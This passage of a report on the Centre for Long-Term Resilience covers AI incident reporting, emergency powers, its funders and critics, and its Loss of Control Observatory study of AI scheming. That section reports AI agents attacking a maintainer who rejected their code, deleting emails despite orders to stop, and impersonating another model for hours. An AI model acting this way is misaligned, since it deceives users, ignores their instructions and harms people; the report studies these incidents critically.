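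Reports would go to a central hub in DSIT. CLTR suggested that the department start with the most urgent gap and perhaps later collect the reports that other regulators receive. According to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, the hub would speed up investigations of major incidents and give early warning of larger harms. Shaffer Shane compared it to the reporting systems that made aviation and medicine safer. Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, also supported the idea, arguing that investors want certainty.

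The comparison with aviation has limits, because a near miss between two aircraft is fairly easy to recognise, while a biased answer or bad advice from a chatbot may look ordinary to the person who receives it. Companies also have little reason to report their own failures unless the law requires it. A voluntary hub would therefore probably learn most about incidents that were already public, which DSIT needs the least help to find.

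The nearest measure the government has taken is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, under which providers of essential services would have to report more kinds of harmful cyber incident to their regulators. When an MP asked whether these rules would cover new kinds of failure in AI systems that run critical infrastructure, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, relied on the bill's general threshold for reporting (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A failing AI system would presumably count if it caused a serious enough cyber incident, but a harmful AI therapist would not. Senior lawmakers have complained that the bill does not deal with AI effectively, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*. The bill was still before the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. It does not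 adopt CLTR's proposal for a central AI hub, since reports would go to sector regulators.

### Preparing for AI emergencies

A reporting hub helps the government learn from harm, but ministers also need to know what they can do in an emergency. CLTR addressed this in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published in September 2025, with proposals for the expected AI bill and for other measures. Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, gives disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors as examples of the incidents CLTR meant.

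The AI team has since described how a government response might escalate. It could begin with a meeting between officials and a model's developer, and end with emergency powers if the model threatened national infrastructure. Existing reporting rules would be too slow for such a response. The EU's AI Act gives companies between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, while the team thinks an emergency response may need information within hours or even minutes.

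On 3 February 2026, CLTR published another report, on how the government can govern the risk of loss of control. Less than three weeks later, an MP asked DSIT how departments were coordinating their preparations for such scenarios. The question was close to CLTR's subject, but many others were discussing it too. In a reply also copied by Parallel Parliament, Narayan pointed to AISI's research and acknowledged that many experts took the possibility seriously. Research does not determine who would take charge in an emergency, which is what CLTR usually asks about any extreme risk. The AI bill's delay also leaves CLTR without the law it had hoped to use, but the coming review of the Civil Contingencies Act offers another route.

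### The Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has also begun to collect evidence of AI failures itself. It published a prototype of the Loss of Control Observatory on 2 February 2026, and *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) later described the observatory's method and first results. The paper defines scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that an AI system's users or developers do not share. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests, but a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and researchers may create a situation so artificial that the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

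People who see an AI system do something alarming often post a screenshot, so the team searched X (formerly Twitter) for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation. A cheap language model removed the clearly irrelevant posts, and a stronger one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored the rest from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence of disobedience or concealment, and a scheming-related explanation had to be more plausible than a mundane one. The team then merged posts about the same event.

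| Stage, for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The only incident to score 8 involved an AI agent that offered code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. A third agent failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours.

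No incident scored 9, and 516 of the 698 scored exactly 5, so a threshold one point higher would have left only 182. An incident also counts if it involves only disobedience or only concealment, so the total is not a count of AI systems that schemed in the full sense. Shaffer Shane and colleagues add that incompetence may explain the more damaging cases better than any hidden goal. For example, a coding agent that deleted a live system holding two and a half years of students' work may have misjudged what its command would do.

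To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and Claude's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77. This suggests Claude scored posts about as consistently as a person would. It does not show how many of the 698 incidents are real, because the team chose the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour, whereas real cases are very rare among the posts Claude had to read. If Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to one in a thousand of the 183,420 posts, it would add about 180 false reports, a fifth of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot detect an error rate that low. Some of the reports Claude judged were also about Claude itself.

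The increase in incidents received the most attention. The team found 65 in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many, while the number of posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore cannot easily explain the whole rise. But several companies released more capable agents during those months, and many more people were using them, so incidents could have risen fivefold even if each agent had become no more likely to misbehave. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that users may also have become better at documenting what they saw.

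Later figures make the trend less clear. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) put the total for the year so far at over 1,600. July may have been a record for a calendar month, but its count was close to the 319 incidents of February and March. Unless the team changed its method, reports fell sharply in the spring and then recovered.

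AISI paid for the Observatory's prototype through its Challenge Fund, which is more tangible government support than any of the team's other projects has had. The funding shows that officials thought the method worth trying, but not that the results have changed any policy. CLTR has continued to develop the Observatory, and in September 2026 it advertised for a product manager to work on it one day a week for six months.

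With more staff, the Observatory could extend its search to sites such as Reddit and GitHub, but the figure it most needs is the number of times an AI system could have misbehaved and did not. Researchers would have to compare the incidents with that number to know whether AI systems are becoming more likely to scheme, and only the AI companies can estimate it. In August 2026, the Observatory called on the companies to monitor and disclose serious loss of control incidents.

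## How have funders, evaluators and critics judged CLTR?

Public records show that funders have repeatedly backed CLTR, with grants worth over $12 million since 2021, but most have published little about why. Founders Pledge, a donor adviser, has published the fullest outside recommendation. It repeats CLTR's main claims of influence without estimating how much difference CLTR made. The published criticism is mostly about the effective altruism movement around CLTR, and little of it addresses the quality of CLTR's advice.

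### The Founders Pledge recommendation

Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give part of their wealth to charity. It published its profile of CLTR in August 2023, according to the EA Forum, three months before the Bletchley Park summit.

Founders Pledge based much of its case for CLTR on Britain's importance. It argued that the UK has unusual influence over new technology because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London and there are specialists in extreme risks at Oxford and Cambridge. It thought other countries might adopt British policies because the UK has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, a close alliance with the United States and the world's sixth-largest economy. It also cited Sunak's wish to make Britain the "home of global AI safety regulation".

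That last point has become less convincing because Parliament has still not passed the promised law on frontier AI, so other countries have no British statute to copy. The rest of the argument is more convincing, but it shows only that a successful British think tank would matter, and whether CLTR is successful depends on its record.

Founders Pledge called that record "proven" and credited CLTR with contributing to the Defence AI Strategy, the Biological Security Strategy and the changes to the National Security Risk Assessment. "Proven" is too strong. Government documents make it plausible that CLTR made some contribution to the two strategies, but the evidence that it helped lengthen the risk assessment's horizon is weak.

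The profile also contains little that a donor could check. It links to an outline of the recommendations that the Ministry of Defence adopted, which is very probably the article by Whittlestone and her co-authors. It quotes no minister, official or rival think tank. The rest of its evidence is mostly a list of CLTR's activities, such as oral evidence to Parliament's national security committee and opinion articles in the *Financial Times* and *The Times*'s Red Box. Founders Pledge may have checked CLTR's claims with officials in private, but it does not report doing so.

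The profile also does not estimate cost-effectiveness or counterfactual influence. One could make a rough estimate by multiplying how much CLTR raised a policy's chance of adoption by the harm the policy should prevent, then dividing by the cost of the work. A 20-percentage-point increase in that chance would make the work ten times as valuable as a two-point increase, yet the public record might look the same in both cases. Any such estimate would be speculative, which may be why Founders Pledge left it out, but without one a donor cannot compare CLTR with other charities.

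According to the profile, CLTR planned to grow from nine people to fifteen by 2025, and the company's accounts suggest that it did so on time. The profile gives no targets for its other plans, which were to advise policymakers, produce research and develop its network.

Founders Pledge also has a stake in CLTR's success. It lists CLTR in *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* and has acted as the receiving charity for other donors' grants to CLTR. Its recommendation and its members' funding should be counted as one judgement. This is no sign of bad faith, since an adviser will naturally fund what it recommends.

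### Who has paid for CLTR

| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,013,000 |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $885,000 |
| By June 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, other grants | about $900,000 |
| In the 2022 annual report | Unnamed private foundation | over £1 million |
| In the 2022 annual report | Powoki Foundation | $100,000 |
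| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn | $803,500 |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 |
| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years, plus up to £3 million in matching |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $1,083,000 |
| 2025 | Jaan Tallinn | $565,000, including $38,000 in matching |

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is CLTR's most regular known donor. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks a panel of "recommenders" to assess applicants. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists his first grant, the third largest of that round, under CLTR's legal name, Alpenglow Group Limited. His next grant appears in the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021). According to the EA Forum, the fund had given CLTR over $2.8 million in total by June 2022, so other grants made up about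 $900,000.

In 2023, the panel recommended only $60,000 from Tallinn through the main process, but he had already approved an advance of $577,000, which replaced the recommended amount. He gave another $226,500 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme running at the same time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also listed $769,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

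Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) describes the largest grant, which was £4 million. Open Philanthropy also promised to match, pound for pound, up to £3 million that CLTR raised elsewhere. If CLTR raised the full £3 million, the total would be £10 million. CLTR announced the grant and opened the match fund on 10 October 2024, according to a copy of the notice on Longterm Wiki.

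Tallinn and Open Philanthropy account for about three-quarters of the recorded money, even without the matching. The record leaves out gifts from individuals and any money from Founders Pledge's members. The unnamed foundation seems to come from outside CLTR's usual circle. According to the EA Forum, it focuses on impact investing, social responsibility and grants that benefit poorer countries. Its support may be the most independent endorsement on the list, but nobody can check that without knowing which foundation it is.

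### What the grants show about results

Funders award grants mainly for the work they expect an organisation to do. They may support one with a thin record because they trust its founders, or give nothing to one with an excellent record because that organisation already has enough money. Grants to CLTR are therefore better evidence of funders' confidence in it than of its past influence.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which gave CLTR $100,000, explained its reasons most clearly. In EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), Michelle Hutchinson, one of the fund's managers, wrote that CLTR seemed to have succeeded in making contact with researchers and policymakers, but was only "in the early stages of seeing concrete outputs". Her main worry was that research on the long-term future might not produce enough specific policy recommendations, which would be "a major block on CLTR's theory of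 change". She called the grant preliminary and planned to consider a larger one in the next round if CLTR still needed more money.

*Future Proof* came out two months later with costed proposals, which largely answered her. Since then, CLTR has struggled less to produce proposals than to get ministers to adopt the most ambitious ones. The standard for the grant was also fairly low, since the fund made 26 grants from the 58 applications it considered in detail.

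Another of the fund's managers, Max Daniel, raised a more basic doubt in the same report, while discussing a different grantee. He thought that in many cases "literally no one in the world" could say whether improving a particular institution's decisions would do more good than harm. He preferred to back people who worked full-time on one field and knew its policy context. CLTR's AI and biosecurity teams fit that description well. Its proposals for a Chief Risk Officer and the three lines model are closer to the general reform he doubted, although better government preparation for a pandemic seems unlikely to leave anyone worse off.

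The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are harder to interpret because of how it makes them. Each recommender estimates how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and software then distributes the money by giving each recommender a turn. The Fund warns that this favours organisations that at least one recommender is "excited to fund", so the results do not represent the recommenders' average opinion.

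The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows that CLTR had strong support from some assessors but not all. The main panel recommended $527,000 for CLTR, a panel concerned with freedom recommended $38,000, and a panel concerned with fairness recommended nothing. A simulated recommender that averaged everyone's valuations also recommended nothing, but it did the same for most of the other recipients, so this result does not mean that CLTR was judged a failure. The fund allows recommenders to disown a grant publicly, and none disowned the grant to CLTR.

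Tallinn's support fell by about half from 2024 to 2025. His advisers may have thought less of CLTR's work, or may have decided it needed less money after Open Philanthropy's grant, but the published figures don't show which.

Repeated grants are better evidence than a single one, because a returning donor has had the chance to see what the earlier money achieved. Some of the assessors also returned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was a recommender in the second round of 2021 and in 2025, and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) also names him, alongside Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd, who both write about effective altruism. They know the field well, but that doesn't mean they have seen what happened inside a British government department.

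Open Philanthropy's grant is probably the strongest endorsement of CLTR, since it is large, lasts three years and lets CLTR decide how to spend the money. But the only reason Open Philanthropy published for the grant is that CLTR's work "falls within our focus areas" of AI and biosecurity. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a page from the foundation that supplies much of Open Philanthropy's money, gives the same reason, which doesn't depend on how well CLTR has performed.

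### Judgements from outside the circle of funders

Few independent assessments of CLTR are public. The EA Forum's entry on CLTR lists the organisation's funders and the Founders Pledge recommendation but does not assess its work.

Some of the praise comes from people who helped produce the work they praised. CSER (2022) reported that *Future Proof* had been well received "at the highest levels", but did not name anyone who had received it well, and also described CSER's own contributions to it. Both of CLTR's founders had been research affiliates at CSER. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had represented CSER in meetings with government, sat on the main panel that recommended most of CLTR's grant from Tallinn. The fund's announcement does not show whether he took part in the decision on CLTR.

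The same CSER report shows how hard it is to separate CLTR's influence from that of its allies. In 2021 Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed extreme risks with the minister Penny Mordaunt and the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that planned for emergencies. Officials were therefore hearing similar arguments directly from CSER in the months around the launch of *Future Proof*. CLTR also supported a report on managing extreme risks by the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, so the Institute may not be a fully detached judge of CLTR.

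Officials have less reason to flatter CLTR. Lord Vallance's answer on DNA screening and the AI Security Institute's funding of the Loss of Control Observatory both suggest that the government finds CLTR useful, but neither assesses its advice. Parliamentary committees have also taken evidence from CLTR, but they routinely hear from witnesses they end up disagreeing with.

### Effective altruism's influence on UK policy

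The criticism that names CLTR most directly is *Effective Altruism Is Infiltrating UK Politics and It's Time We Woke Up*, by Matteo Tiratelli (2023), a sociologist at University College London. He cited a Cabinet Office source who said that research centres linked to effective altruism had built a "revolving door" with the civil service, and he gave CLTR as an example. He put its funding at over £2 million a year, with a substantial share from Tallinn and the American author Sam Harris. That was not far below the £2.7 million that IPPR, a long-established think tank on the left, raised in 2021.

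His figure is plausible, because the public grants for 2021 and 2022 come to roughly £1.7 million a year and gifts from individuals such as Harris could explain the difference. This was a lot of money for such a small organisation.

The term "revolving door" is also fair in one sense, since both founders came from the civil service and CLTR helps to place experts in government. But the term usually implies that people profit from their contacts, and CLTR has no product to sell to the departments it advises. A placement is more worrying if the department does not know who funds the organisation that arranged it, or hears from no one else.

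Tiratelli's main complaint about policy, that effective altruists are drawn to market-friendly solutions, does not fit CLTR. His example was a campaign to loosen planning rules for housing, whereas CLTR has asked for binding rules on frontier AI, compulsory DNA screening and a new statutory institute. Tiratelli is not hostile to everything in the movement, and disclosed that since 2014 he had followed its call to give away a tenth of his income.

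Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) criticised the movement's ties to the government's AI taskforce shortly before the Bletchley Park summit. It pointed to Paul Christiano, a taskforce member who had worked at OpenAI and been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. DSIT did not answer the outlet's question about whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The questions about conflicts of interest are reasonable, but they concern Christiano and the taskforce, not CLTR.

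Shared funding is a more direct problem for CLTR. In the first half of 2021, Tallinn's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund included $1,013,000 for CLTR, $145,000 for CSER and $171,000 for the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. A minister who heard the same warning from a think tank, a Cambridge research centre and a group of parliamentarians might take it for three independent opinions. The warning could still be correct, and donors often choose organisations that already agree with them, but agreement among the three should count for less than agreement among bodies with different backers.

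CLTR describes itself as "independent and non-partisan" and says it offers government "genuinely impartial thinking". It says it takes from effective altruism mainly the focus on problems that are important, neglected and tractable. It also cites social justice, particularly concern for victims of disasters such as Covid-19. Its claim to be non-partisan is well supported, since it advised Conservative ministers, briefed Labour in opposition and kept its access after Labour won.

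Independence from funders is harder to judge. General-support grants leave CLTR free to choose its projects, and there is no public evidence that a donor has dictated its advice. Donors can still influence an organisation without giving instructions, because one that gets most of its money from two sources will know what work they like to fund. CLTR has recently shifted its emphasis towards AI and biological risks, the two areas that Open Philanthropy gave as the reason for its grant. But CLTR had worked on both from the start, and AI had become far more capable in the meantime, so the shift may have had nothing to do with its funders.
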